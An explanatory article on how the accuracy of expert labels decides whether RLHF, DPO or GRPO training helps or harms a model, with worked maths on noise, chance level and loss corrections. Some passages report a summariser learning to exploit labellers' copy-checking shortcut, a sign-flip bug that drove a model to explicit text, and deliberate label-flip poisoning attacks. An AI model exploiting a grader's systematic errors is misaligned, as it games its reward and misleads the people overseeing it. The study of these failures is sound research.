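# How the Reliability of Human Expert Feedback Decides Whether Training on It Helps or Harms

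## How models learn from human judgements, and what counts as reliable feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of what it does. Developers use it when nobody can write down a rule for good behaviour but people can recognise it, as with a helpful answer, a faithful summary or a backflip by a simulated robot. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made this work with deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They hired contractors to watch pairs of one- to two-second video clips and pick the better clip in each pair. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of this feedback was enough for a program to learn most of the robot tasks and Atari games they tried. Developers of language models now use the same method with written answers instead of clips, and with experts instead of contractors where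 the subject requires it.

Even experts make mistakes. Whether training on their feedback still works depends on how many mistakes they make and, at least as much, on what kind.

### From one choice to a changed model

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe to take with the blood thinner warfarin, and the model writes two answers. Answer A warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding and suggests calling a pharmacist. Answer B says ordinary doses are safe. A doctor reads both and picks A. This produces a preference pair, which consists of two outputs for the same prompt and a label marking the better one.

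From thousands of such pairs a developer trains a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. In words, the further one answer's score lies above the other's, the more likely an expert is to pick it. In symbols, with r(A) and r(B) for the two scores:

P(expert picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

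Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points estimates each player's chance of winning.

Training adjusts the scores to make the experts' actual choices more probable under the formula, and the more surprising the choice, the larger the adjustment. If A already leads by three points, another vote for A produces an adjustment of about 0.05 out of a maximum of 1, while a vote for B produces one of 0.95 in the other direction. A few wrong labels on easy questions can therefore narrow the gap between the scores considerably. Christiano and colleagues guarded against this by assuming a 10% chance that the human answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at some constant rate even when one option is plainly better.

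The reward model then replaces the doctor as the judge of answers. The model being trained, called the policy, writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, which keeps the policy from producing gibberish that scores well.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and computes scores from the policy. An answer's implicit score is a constant β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. These scores go into the same Bradley–Terry formula. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) presents the two training objectives side by side, and they have the same form. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of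 Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) uses a β of 0.5. At that value, a policy that has doubled the probability of answer A and halved that of answer B implicitly predicts that the doctor will pick A two times in three.

Neither route has a built-in step that checks the label. If the doctor had clicked B by accident, training would have raised the score of the all-clear and lowered the score of the warning, and the policy would have become slightly more likely to tell people that the mix is safe.

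### Other forms of feedback

Choosing between two outputs is only one way to judge. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes feedback that evaluates behaviour from feedback that instructs. An expert can evaluate a single output by approving or rejecting it. An expert can also instruct by giving action advice, which means naming a better action than the one the system took. For example, the owner of a household robot might tell it to put down the mop and start with the vacuum cleaner.

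Expert judgement can also reach a model indirectly, through an answer key. An expert writes down the correct answer to a problem once, and a program marks every attempt against it. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of errors in this kind of automatic checking. Typically, the model produces a batch of answers to one problem, the checker gives each a 1 or a 0, and training makes the answers that score above the batch average more likely. An expert's mistake in the key differs from a doctor's misclick because the program marks every attempt at that problem against the wrong answer throughout training.

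### Reliability, error rate and chance level

Feedback reliability, q, is the probability that a piece of feedback matches the correct judgement. The error rate, ε, is the probability that it reverses the correct judgement, so for a two-way choice ε = 1 − q. For example, a doctor who picks the better answer in 80 of 100 pairs has a reliability of 0.8 and an error rate of 0.2. Gao and colleagues cite estimated error rates of 19% to 37% for crowd workers on one benchmark.

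Chance level is the accuracy of blind guessing, which is 1/2 for a two-way choice and 1/K for K equally likely options. If labelling errors are random, training stops helping when label accuracy falls to chance and starts to harm below it. Whether a given accuracy is above chance depends on the number of options. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked labellers to pick the best of four summaries, and the labellers' choices matched the researchers' own only 38% of the time. That would be below chance with two options, but guessing among four gives 25%, so the labels still carried information.

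A high error rate can mean poor experts or hard pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an expert sometimes picks the lower-scoring answer, and does so more often the closer the two scores are. *Revisiting scaling laws*, a 2026 paper on reward optimization, reports an experiment with 300,000 labels drawn from this formula. Although no simulated rater was careless or hostile, 33.6% of the labels differed from those a noise-free rater would have given. If every pair had the same gap in score, an error rate of a third would correspond to a gap of about 0.7 points, which is small enough to make the better answer hard to pick.

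Feedback can also be unreliable because the expert is the wrong one for the question. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) model an expert's choice between two answers by multiplying the gap between the answers' scores by a "rationality" parameter that varies with both the expert and the pair. If the scores are two points apart, the expert picks the better answer 88% of the time at a parameter of 1, 62% at 0.25 and 50% at zero. A cardiologist might be near 1 on blood thinners and near zero on skin rashes, so a single q for a person is an average over the questions that person happened to get.

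A grader that approves or rejects outputs can err in two ways, so measuring its reliability takes two numbers. The true positive rate is the share of correct outputs that the grader approves, and the false positive rate is the share of incorrect outputs that it approves. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, subtract the false positive rate from the true positive rate to get Youden's index, J. J is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for an uninformative one and negative for a misleading one. Gupta and Joshi report that a language model grading mathematics answers approved 33.6% of the wrong ones and rejected 16.2% of the right ones, which gives a true positive rate of 83.8% and a J of about 0.50.

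A useless grader can still have high accuracy. If only one attempt in ten is correct, a grader that rejects everything is right 90% of the time, but its true and false positive rates are both zero, so their difference, J, is also zero. When a grader rejects correct attempts and accepts incorrect ones at the same rate ε, J = 1 − 2ε, which reaches zero when reliability falls to one half.

### What "50% noise" means

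Researchers deliberately add errors to training data in two ways, and they often use the same terms for both. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) notes that studies of image classification replace the true label with a random one, whereas researchers can model noise in preference data by swapping the chosen and rejected answers.

If researchers start with 1,000 correctly labelled preference pairs and replace 500 of the labels with coin flips, about 250 of the new labels will be correct by chance. A corruption rate (the share of labels replaced) of 50% therefore produces an error rate of about 25%, and reliability is still about 75%. If the researchers instead flip 500 labels to the opposite answer, all 500 are wrong, and the dataset contains no information about which answer is correct. When labels are replaced at random, the corruption rate is twice the error rate if there are two options.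 With four options, a random replacement is right only one time in four, so replacing half the labels makes about 37.5% of them wrong.

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. That 10% is a corruption rate in this sense, and it reverses only 5% of clear-cut choices because a random answer picks the right option half the time. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) builds the same assumption into the labels by counting a vote for one option as 95% for that option and 5% for the other.

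| Work | Figure in the paper | What happens to the labels | Resulting error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | 10% random responses | coin flip replaces the choice | 5% |
| Gao and colleagues | 45% noise rate | reversal | 45% |
| Wu | 50% corruption | reversal | 50% |
| Afsharrad and colleagues | 50% random label noise | random draw from a seven-step scale | about 21%, plus 7% turned into ties |

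The last two rows show how badly a noise percentage can be misread. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped the labels on half the pairs and found that the reward model's accuracy fell to chance. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, replaced half the labels with random ones, and their reward model still averaged 0.757 on a standard benchmark, against 0.843 with clean labels. Their labels ran from "much worse" to "much better" in seven steps, so a random replacement had three chances in seven of pointing the wrong way. The score fell close to chance, at 0.532, only when they replaced every label. The two experiments used different models and data, which may explain some of the contrast. But Wu's smaller reward model also kept its accuracy above 61% with 30% of labels swapped, which suggests that much of the contrast arises because random replacement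 reverses fewer labels than swapping does.

Experiments that replace expert judgements with random ones also cannot show what happens when experts are wrong more often than right, because replacing even 100% of the judgements only reduces the feedback to guesswork.

### Random errors, systematic errors and opposed experts

Two doctors who compare pairs of answers can both be 80% reliable and still affect a model very differently. One is tired and misclicks on every fifth pair, whatever the answers contain. The other always picks the worse answer when it cites a medical journal, which happens in a fifth of the pairs, and judges the rest correctly. The tired doctor's mistakes don't consistently favour any trait, so they largely cancel out over many pairs. But a model can learn to add citations from the other doctor, whose mistakes all reward them.

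The tired doctor makes random errors, which do not depend on anything in the output being judged. The doctor with a weakness for citations makes systematic errors, which recur whenever an output has a certain property. Gupta and Joshi make the same distinction. They note that systematic errors follow a pattern, so training can teach a model to exploit them or steer clear of them, whereas random errors give it no pattern to learn. Random errors can be more frequent in one direction than the other. A grader that rejects 30% of good answers and approves 5% of bad ones still errs at random, as long as chance alone determines which answers it misjudges.

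Asking an expert to judge the same pair again exposes random errors, because the verdicts will differ, but it doesn't expose systematic ones. Metz and colleagues call random errors imprecision and systematic errors bias. They point out that bias, such as a preference for long or expert-sounding outputs, is hard to measure without a trusted reference.

Ziegler and colleagues encountered what looks like a systematic error in real labels. They trained a model on 60,000 human choices to summarise articles well, but it learned mostly to copy. In its summaries, 71% of sentences for Reddit posts and 98% for news stories were taken whole from the source. Labellers still preferred its summaries to ones written by people, 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news. Copying kept the summaries accurate, which may explain part of the preference. The researchers also suspected that labellers could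 work faster by mainly checking whether a sentence appeared in the article than by weighing the whole summary, and that quality control had missed this shortcut.

An opposed expert is a source whose judgements are wrong more often than right. Malice is one cause, and *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) separates deliberate reversal from noise due to annotation mistakes. A reversed standard has the same effect even without malice. Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that flipped the sign of both the reward and the drift penalty, so the model was trained towards text that labellers would rate poorly, but its writing stayed fluent. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after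 training had finished.

### Three meanings of "harm"

When researchers report that bad feedback harmed a model, they may be making any of three comparisons. The mildest claim is that the model did worse than the clean baseline, which is the result of the same training with correct feedback. Afsharrad and colleagues measured this kind of harm when flawed labels lowered a reward model's score from 0.843 to 0.757, which was still far better than guessing.

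A stricter comparison is with the untrained baseline, the model before feedback training, because it shows whether the training was worth doing. Gao and colleagues measured how often the trained model's answers beat those of its earlier version. With 45% of labels reversed, the trained model still won more than half the time. Training made the model worse when 50% were reversed, as it then won less than half the time.

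The most severe result is performance below chance, which requires a signal that favours wrong answers, not just a lack of information. Rad and colleagues found that continued training with graders whose J was negative drove accuracy towards zero. Puri and Prakash also produced below-chance performance, starting from a reward model that never scored harmful advice above sound advice in 799 test pairs. They trained it on 1,000 pairs with the labels reversed. It then scored the harmful answer higher in 87.6% of the tests after training on medical pairs and in 97.6% after training on financial pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

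Studies differ in which of these comparisons they report, and the choice can reverse the conclusion. The model that Gao and colleagues trained at 45% noise did worse than the clean baseline but better than the untrained one, so the result supports both "noise harms training" and "noisy feedback still helps". Comparison with chance is not always possible either, because nobody knows what blind guessing would score on a task such as an open-ended essay.

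The effect of reversed labels also depends on which part of the system is tested. With half the labels reversed, Wu found that picking answers with the corrupted reward model was no better or worse than picking at random, whereas Gao and colleagues found that performance fell below the untrained baseline. This is probably because Wu used the reward model only to choose among finished answers from an unchanged model, while Gao and colleagues used DPO, which trained the model itself on the random labels.

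## Mathematical analysis of random errors: why chance level is the dividing line

When experts err at random, their feedback moves a model in the right direction on average if it is wrong 45% of the time, but in the wrong direction if it is wrong 55% of the time. The explanation is a short piece of algebra about how good a rule appears when the labels used to check it contain errors. Here, a rule is any fixed way of picking the better answer in a pair, such as a reward model or "pick the answer that mentions a pharmacist".

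### Measured error and true error

A rule's true error, e, is the share of pairs in which it picks the worse answer. Developers can't observe e because they don't know for certain which answers are worse. They can only observe the rule's measured error, which is the share of pairs in which it disagrees with the experts' labels.

Suppose chance reverses each label with probability ε, whatever the pair contains. The rule can then disagree with a label in two ways. It may be right while the label is wrong, which has probability (1 − e) × ε, or it may be wrong while the label is right, which has probability e × (1 − ε). If both are wrong they agree, because there are only two options. Adding the two cases gives:

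measured error = (1 − e) × ε + e × (1 − ε) = ε + (1 − 2ε) × e

The table applies this to three rules.

| Error rate of the labels | Measured error of a rule with 10% true error | Measured error of a rule with 30% true error | Measured error of a rule that is always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 30% | 100% |
| 20% | 26% | 38% | 80% |
| 40% | 42% | 46% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 58% | 54% | 40% |
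| 80% | 74% | 62% | 20% |

Training selects the rule that best fits the labels. When the label error rate ε is below one half, 1 − 2ε is positive, so the rule with the lowest true error also has the lowest measured error. Label errors make every good rule look worse than it is, but they don't change the ranking. When ε is above one half, 1 − 2ε is negative and the ranking reverses, so the rule that is always wrong fits the labels best.

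When exactly half the labels are wrong, every rule has a measured error of 50%, and no amount of data can show which is better. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) reversed 10%, 30% or 50% of a set of labels that recorded which of two preferences was stronger. It used the 10% and 30% settings to test robustness, and the 50% setting to test what happens without the labels.

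Computer scientists have studied this model of random reversals since at least 1988, when Dana Angluin and Philip Laird analysed it.

Many graders err more in one direction than the other. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) allows for this in preference data with two error rates, one for each direction. For a grader that approves or rejects single outputs, the same reasoning gives a formula in which Youden's index, J, takes the place of 1 − 2ε. If an output is correct with probability p, then:

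probability of approval = false positive rate + J × p

When J is positive, outputs that are more likely to be correct are also more likely to be approved, but unequal error rates shift the point at which approval becomes more likely than rejection. A grader that approves 70% of correct outputs and 5% of incorrect ones has a J of 0.65, yet it approves an output that is 60% likely to be correct only 44% of the time. A model trained to predict the grader's usual verdict would reject that output, even though the output is probably correct. A model that only ranks outputs by their chance of approval would still place those more likely to be correct higher.

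### The cost in labels

A random error rate below one half doesn't change which rule is best, but it makes that rule harder to find. With perfect labels, the measured error rates of the rules with 10% and 30% true error differ by 20 percentage points. With 40% of labels reversed, they differ by only 4 points, and in a small sample chance can easily hide a gap that small. The effect of chance shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a gap one fifth as large takes 5², or 25, times as many labels. When a fraction ε of labels is reversed, the multiplier is 1/(1 − 2ε)².

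| Error rate (ε) | Remaining share of the gap (1 − 2ε) | Labels needed, compared with correct labels | Correct labels that 10,000 such labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 times | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 times | 6,400 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 4 times | 2,500 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 25 times | 400 |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 100 times | 100 |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | 2,500 times | 4 |

Raising the error rate from 40% to 45% quadruples the amount of feedback needed, just as raising it from 0% to 25% does. Feedback from an expert who is barely better than chance is therefore useful in theory, but close to useless on any real budget.

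The multiplier assumes the same error rate on every pair. About a third of the labels were wrong in the simulated comparisons in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, which would give a multiplier of about nine. But those errors fell mostly on close pairs, and the labels on clear-cut pairs were mostly correct. The researchers found the same scaling trend as with noise-free labels, with a slightly looser fit. Their theorem for noisy labels also predicts that trend, but only with more comparisons.

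Close pairs are a separate problem because an expert's error rate on them can be arbitrarily close to one half. Statisticians describe such data with the Tsybakov noise condition, which limits how common nearly undecidable cases can be. *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (2026) settled the decades-old question of how fast the best possible method can learn under this condition. Halving the remaining gap between the learned rule and the best one takes about twice as many labels if nearly undecidable cases are very rare, and nearly four times as many if they are very common.

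### How errors shrink the gap between scores

The sign of 1 − 2ε determines which answer gets the higher score. The size of the gap also matters, because the reward model's scores have to outweigh the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

Take a clear-cut pair in which a faultless expert would always pick A, and suppose a model currently gives A a winning probability of P. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, each vote for A widens the gap with a force of 1 − P, and each vote for B narrows it with a force of P. If experts pick B by mistake with probability ε, the two forces balance when (1 − ε)(1 − P) = εP. This happens at P = 1 − ε, so the model learns to predict A exactly as often as the experts choose it. The score gap that gives this probability is:

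learned gap = ln((1 − ε)/ε)

With 10% errors the gap is 2.2 points, and with 40% it is 0.41. It is zero at 50% and −0.41 at 60%. With no errors, the forces never balance, so the gap keeps growing until something else stops it, such as the end of training.

In DPO, the gap determines how much training changes the odds that the model writes A instead of B. With the β of 0.5 that Gao and colleagues used, a gap of 2.2 means that training multiplies those odds by 81. With 40% errors the odds grow by a factor of 2.25, and with 60% they shrink by the same factor. Random errors below one half therefore still let training move the model in the right direction, but not as far.

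### More feedback makes bad feedback worse

The usual remedy for noisy judgements is to collect more of them. Condorcet, the French philosopher and mathematician, worked out in 1785 when this succeeds. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, state his jury theorem in both directions. Suppose N people vote independently on a two-way question, N is odd, and each is right with probability q. The probability that the majority is right is the sum, over every number h from (N + 1)/2 up to N, of the probability that exactly h voters are right:

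P(majority right) = Σ (N choose h) × q^h × (1 − q)^(N − h)

If q is above one half, this probability rises towards 1 as voters join. If q is below one half, it falls towards 0.

| Voters | Majority right if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

A model trained on thousands of comparisons works somewhat like a majority vote, because labels on similar pairs combine to push its scores up or down. If the experts are right 40% of the time, buying ten times as many labels will make the model more consistently wrong.

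Owen, Grofman and Feld proved that when voters differ in accuracy, only their average accuracy matters for large groups. A big panel in which 55% of members are right 80% of the time and the other 45% are right only 20% of the time has an average accuracy of 53%, so its majority is almost always right. If the average is exactly one half, the majority's accuracy ends up somewhere between about 39% and 61% as the group grows, depending on how skill varies among members.

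### More than two options

With more than two options, labels can be wrong most of the time and still teach the right answer. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) defines uniform noise as errors that occur at a constant rate and fall evenly on all the wrong options. If there are K options, a rule that picks a wrong one will then agree with a wrong label by luck with probability ε/(K − 1). Working through the same two cases as before gives:

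measured error = ε + (1 − εK/(K − 1)) × true error

The multiplier reaches zero when ε = 1 − 1/K, which is the error rate of random guessing: 75% for four options and 90% for ten. It stays positive as long as the correct label is more common than any single wrong one.

Errors do less harm when they are spread evenly across the wrong answers. If experts choose among ten diagnoses and are right 30% of the time, the correct diagnosis is still the most common label when the other 70% of labels are spread evenly across the nine wrong ones. But if 35% of the labels go to the same wrong diagnosis, a model will learn that diagnosis instead.

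In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues tested how well networks learn as their training labels approach chance level. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, which come in ten classes, and added up to 100 randomly labelled examples for each correctly labelled one. At 100 to one, about 11 labels in 101 were correct, compared with 10.1 from guessing alone. Their best network recognised 91% of the digits in a clean test set, and the simplest, a perceptron, recognised 40%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a larger network reached 85% with ten random labels for each correct one.

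These networks had plenty of correct labels, because the researchers kept that number fixed while adding random ones. Reaching 90% accuracy on the digits took about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. The total, including random labels, therefore grew about 23 times, from 22,000 to 510,000. This is very close to the theoretical prediction of about 21.5 times, which is the square of 51/11, because the share of correct labels fell from one in 11 to one in 51 (ignoring random labels that happened to be correct).

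Rolnick and colleagues also made some wrong digit labels more common than others. With 20 random labels for each correct one, this made little difference until the most common wrong label was nearly as common as the right one. They explained their results by looking at how a network adjusts after each batch of examples. The adjustments from random labels point in all directions and roughly cancel, while those from correct labels point in the same direction. When the researchers simulated an infinitely large batch, in which the cancelling is perfect, adding noise made each adjustment smaller without changing its direction, and it no longer reduced accuracy. They warn that these findings apply to non-adversarial noise, and that clean labels always did better than the same number of noisy ones.

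### A guarantee for preference training

Preference training differs considerably from image classification. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) proved a theorem that covers DPO and several similar methods directly. They assume that each of N preference labels has a probability ε of being randomly reversed. They also assume that the model's internal representations of the prompts form two clusters, one where a certain reply is better and one where the opposite reply is better. They define risk as the share of new pairs on which training failed to move the model towards the better answer.

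If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the risk is very likely to stay near zero for every error rate up to:

ε = 1/2 − C × √(log N / N)

Here C depends on the shape of the clusters. The theorem's upper limit on the risk doesn't contain ε, so the guarantee is the same for 5% errors as for 40% if both are within the permitted range. More labels widen that range, because √(log N / N) falls from about 0.083 for 1,000 labels to 0.030 for 10,000 and 0.011 for 100,000.

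Subtracting those figures from one half does not give a safe error rate. The constants in the full version of the theorem make C larger than 400, so the formula doesn't cover even error-free labels until N reaches about ten million. Im and Li's experiments found robustness with far fewer labels. The theorem is useful for showing how tolerance changes as data grows, approaching one half but never reaching it.

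A separate part of the theorem shows, without any assumption about N or the clusters, that the risk at ε = 1/2 is exactly 1/2 when averaged over all the ways the errors might fall. Any pattern of reversed labels is as likely at error rate ε as the opposite pattern is at 1 − ε. Training on opposite labels from the same starting point changes the model in the opposite direction, so every pair that one model gets right, the other gets wrong. The expected risks at ε and 1 − ε therefore add up to 1. At ε = 1/2 the two risks are equal, so each must be 1/2. If models trained with 20% errors get 5% of new pairs wrong on average, models trained with 80% errors will get 95% wrong on average.

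Im and Li measure what training changed relative to the starting model, so a risk of one half means that the changes are no better than coin flips, not that the model answers at random. A capable model trained on pure noise keeps much of what it already knew, with some random damage. This fits Gao and colleagues' result that training on labels reversed half the time left a model somewhat worse than before.

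The proof of robustness covers only a limited number of training steps, during which the model stays close to its starting point. Large networks can eventually memorise individual wrong labels, and the theorem does not cover what happens then.

### Correcting for a known error rate

If a developer knows the error rate, it is possible to undo the average effect of the errors. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, do this by changing the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. Natarajan had worked on classification with noisy labels a decade earlier. Write L for the ordinary DPO loss on the label as given and L′ for the loss if the label were reversed. Robust DPO replaces L with:

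corrected loss = ((1 − ε) × L − ε × L′) / (1 − 2ε)

With 20% errors, this counts each label 1.33 times as given and subtracts 0.33 times its reverse. The label is correct with probability 1 − ε, and the two losses swap places with probability ε. Averaging over these two cases cancels the terms for the reversed answer, leaving exactly the loss that a correct label would have produced.

An older method, conservative DPO, adds the reversed loss instead of subtracting it, so that each label counts as partly wrong. This protects against overconfidence but further shrinks the learned gap, which label errors have already reduced. When 40% of the labels for a clear-cut pair are wrong, the gap falls from 0.41 to 0.08.

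Chowdhury and colleagues compared the methods by training GPT-2 Large, a small language model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They reversed 40% of the labels in 10,000 training pairs and scored the results with a sentiment classifier. After 1,000 steps, ordinary DPO averaged 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and Robust DPO 0.99, the same as DPO with clean labels. When they applied the same correction to a separate reward model, the language model trained with it averaged 0.94, compared with 0.78 without the correction. The test favoured the correction because they knew the error rate and had dropped pairs with nearly equal scores.

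The correction removes the bias that errors cause, but it can't restore the missing information. As ε approaches one half, the divisor 1 − 2ε approaches zero and the weights grow without limit. At 40% errors, each label counts 3 times as given and −2 times reversed. At 49%, it counts 25.5 and −24.5 times, and at 50% the formula divides by zero. Wrong labels get the same large weights, so each mistake affects the model more than it would in ordinary DPO, and only a large number of other labels can cancel it. Chowdhury and colleagues' error bound implies that Robust DPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as DPO needs with clean data, which is the multiplier from the table of costs.

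A wrong estimate of ε can do more damage than no correction. Suppose a developer corrects for 40% errors when the true rate is 60%. In the same average, the terms for the correct answer now cancel, leaving only the loss for labels that are all reversed. On average, the feedback then trains the model as if every label were wrong, instead of 60% of them. Chowdhury and colleagues' theory assumes a known error rate below one half, and in practice they suggest choosing the value that works best on held-out data. If the held-out labels come from the same opposed experts, that check will favour the wrong answer too.

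### Reversals that someone knows about

An expert who usually picks the wrong one of two options is as useful as one who picks the right option just as often, provided the developer knows to reverse the labels. If the expert is wrong 70% of the time, the reversed labels are wrong 30% of the time.

Shapley and Grofman's main theorem extends this to groups. When voters are independent and both options are equally likely in advance, the best decision rule weights each vote by the logarithm of q/(1 − q), the same expression as the learned score gap. A voter who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, and one who is right half the time gets zero. A voter who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so the vote counts for the other option. In their example, two members are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time.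 A simple majority vote is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the two best members alone. Suitable weights raise that to 92.7%.

Reversing an expert's feedback is less informative when there are more options. If an expert choosing among four diagnoses always picks a wrong one, the developer can rule that one out but still has three left.

The labels alone are not enough to detect a reversal, because experts who follow the right standard with 60% errors produce exactly the same data as experts who follow the opposite standard with 40% errors. Telling them apart requires outside information, such as a set of questions with trusted answers. By Condorcet's formula, testing a single expert on 101 such questions is enough to distinguish, with 98% confidence, someone who is right 60% of the time from someone who is right 40% of the time. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*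 (2026) instead uses the model's own current estimates to look for individual reversed labels. Under its assumptions, correctly labelled pairs get a weight of 1 and reversed pairs get a weight below one half. But the proof holds only if those estimates are close to the truth from the start, so the outside information comes from the starting model. Methods that learn during training which experts are opposed have the same problem.

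### When errors are not independent

Nearly all of these results assume that mistakes are independent of one another. Shapley and Grofman illustrate why this matters with a group of three voters who are each right 60% of the time. If the voters are independent, their majority is right 64.8% of the time. If they all copy one member, it is right 60% of the time. In a third case, one of the three is certain to be wrong, but nobody knows which, and the other two are each right 90% of the time. Each voter still has a 60% chance of being right, but the majority is right 81% of the time, and a unanimous vote is always wrong.

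Expert raters tend to be wrong together because they read the same textbooks and see the same misleading evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes the resulting dilemma. Across all questions, experts are plausibly right more often than wrong, but their errors are correlated. If the questions are grouped by the evidence that experts share, their errors may become independent within each group, but in some groups most experts will be below chance. In the entry's version of the theorem for this situation, adding voters still improves accuracy, but only up to a limit below 100%. That limit is the share of questions on which the evidence points the right way, plus half the share on which it points neither way.

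Suppose doctors are right 90% of the time on three quarters of questions, but only 10% of the time on the remaining quarter, where a popular belief misleads them. They are right 70% of the time overall. If they were 70% reliable on every question, the majority of a large enough panel would almost certainly be right on all of them. Because their errors are concentrated, the majority of a large panel will instead almost certainly be wrong on a quarter of the questions.

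A model can avoid this only if it can't tell the misleading questions from the others. Im and Li expect their theorem to hold for uneven error rates, with the average rate in place of ε, because in their setting correct labels on similar prompts outnumber the wrong ones. But if the misleading questions share a recognisable feature, such as a drug that doctors tend to overrate, the errors are systematic and the model can learn them.

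## Mathematical analysis of repeated reinforcement: how a misleading grader drives accuracy towards zero

When experts label a fixed set of answer pairs, slightly misleading labels distort the model only slightly. If 55% of the votes on a pair with one clearly better answer go to the worse answer, the better answer's score settles 0.2 points below the worse answer's.

Reinforcement learning has no such stopping point. Each update makes the kind of output the grader approved more common, and the grader then scores outputs from the changed model. A grader that favours wrong outputs even slightly can therefore make the model worse with every update.

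This matters even when experts label their pairs only once, because in RLHF the reward model acts as the grader from then on. If bad labels have led it to score wrong answers 0.2 points higher than right ones, even that small gap pushes every update in the wrong direction.

### One round of training

Rad and colleagues analysed group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm that compares each output with others for the same prompt. Suppose a model writes eight programs for a programming problem, and two of them work. A perfect grader gives those two a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation to get the output's advantage, which is +1.73 for a working program and −0.58 for a failing one. Training makes outputs with positive advantages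 more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Now suppose the grader makes random errors. From here on, p is the share of the model's outputs for a prompt that are wrong, so the formula for the probability of approval gives an overall approval rate of a = false positive rate + J × (1 − p). The standard deviation of the rewards is σ = √(a(1 − a)). In a large group, a correct output has an average advantage of (true positive rate − a)/σ, and a wrong output has an average advantage of (false positive rate − a)/σ. Subtracting one from the other removes a from the numerator:

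average lead of correct outputs over wrong ones = J/σ

Youden's index, J, therefore decides which kind of output comes out ahead.

### How the share of wrong outputs changes

From this lead, Rad and colleagues derive an equation for how p changes over the course of training:

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Here t counts training steps and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The factor p(1 − p) appears twice. First, training needs both correct and wrong outputs to compare, and p(1 − p) is small when either kind is rare. Second, training changes the odds of an output, and the same change in odds moves a probability less when it is already close to 0 or 1.

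For example, suppose 80% of outputs are wrong and η is 0.1. With a perfect grader, the share of wrong outputs falls by 0.64 percentage points in the next step. If the grader misjudges 25% of correct outputs and 25% of wrong ones, J is 0.5 and the share falls by 0.27 points. If it misjudges 55% of each, J is −0.1 and the share rises by 0.05 points.

Progress is fastest on prompts the model gets right about half the time. With a perfect grader, accuracy improves about a fifth as fast on prompts the model gets wrong 90% of the time, and less than a hundredth as fast on prompts it gets wrong 99% of the time.

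### Above, at and below zero

Since σ, p² and (1 − p)² are all positive, the sign of J alone determines the direction of training. If J is positive, p falls towards 0 and the model ends up always right. If J is zero, only chance can move p. If J is negative, p rises towards 1 and accuracy falls to zero, even if the model started out nearly perfect.

In Rad and colleagues' analysis, a model trained with a noisy grader reaches the same final accuracy as one trained with a perfect grader, only more slowly, as long as J is positive. They sum this up as "rate, not fate". The table applies their equation to graders that accept wrong answers as often as they reject right ones.

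| Error rate in both directions | J | Time for wrong outputs to fall from 90% to 10%, compared with a perfect grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 times |
| 25% | 0.5 | about 2.4 times |
| 45% | 0.1 | about 12 times |
| 50% | 0 | never |
| 55% | −0.1 | never; the reverse change, from 10% to 90%, takes about 12 times |

These times are optimistic for weak graders because the equation follows only the average movement. Real groups are small, so each update also contains chance variation, which doesn't shrink with J. When J is 0.1, this variation can easily hide the weak average movement for long stretches.

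A more detailed form of the equation distinguishes between different correct solutions and between different wrong ones. When J is positive, the model concentrates on the correct approach that was most common at the start, and its remaining errors spread out across different mistakes. When J is negative, the model concentrates on its most common mistake, and its correct answers spread out across different approaches as they disappear.

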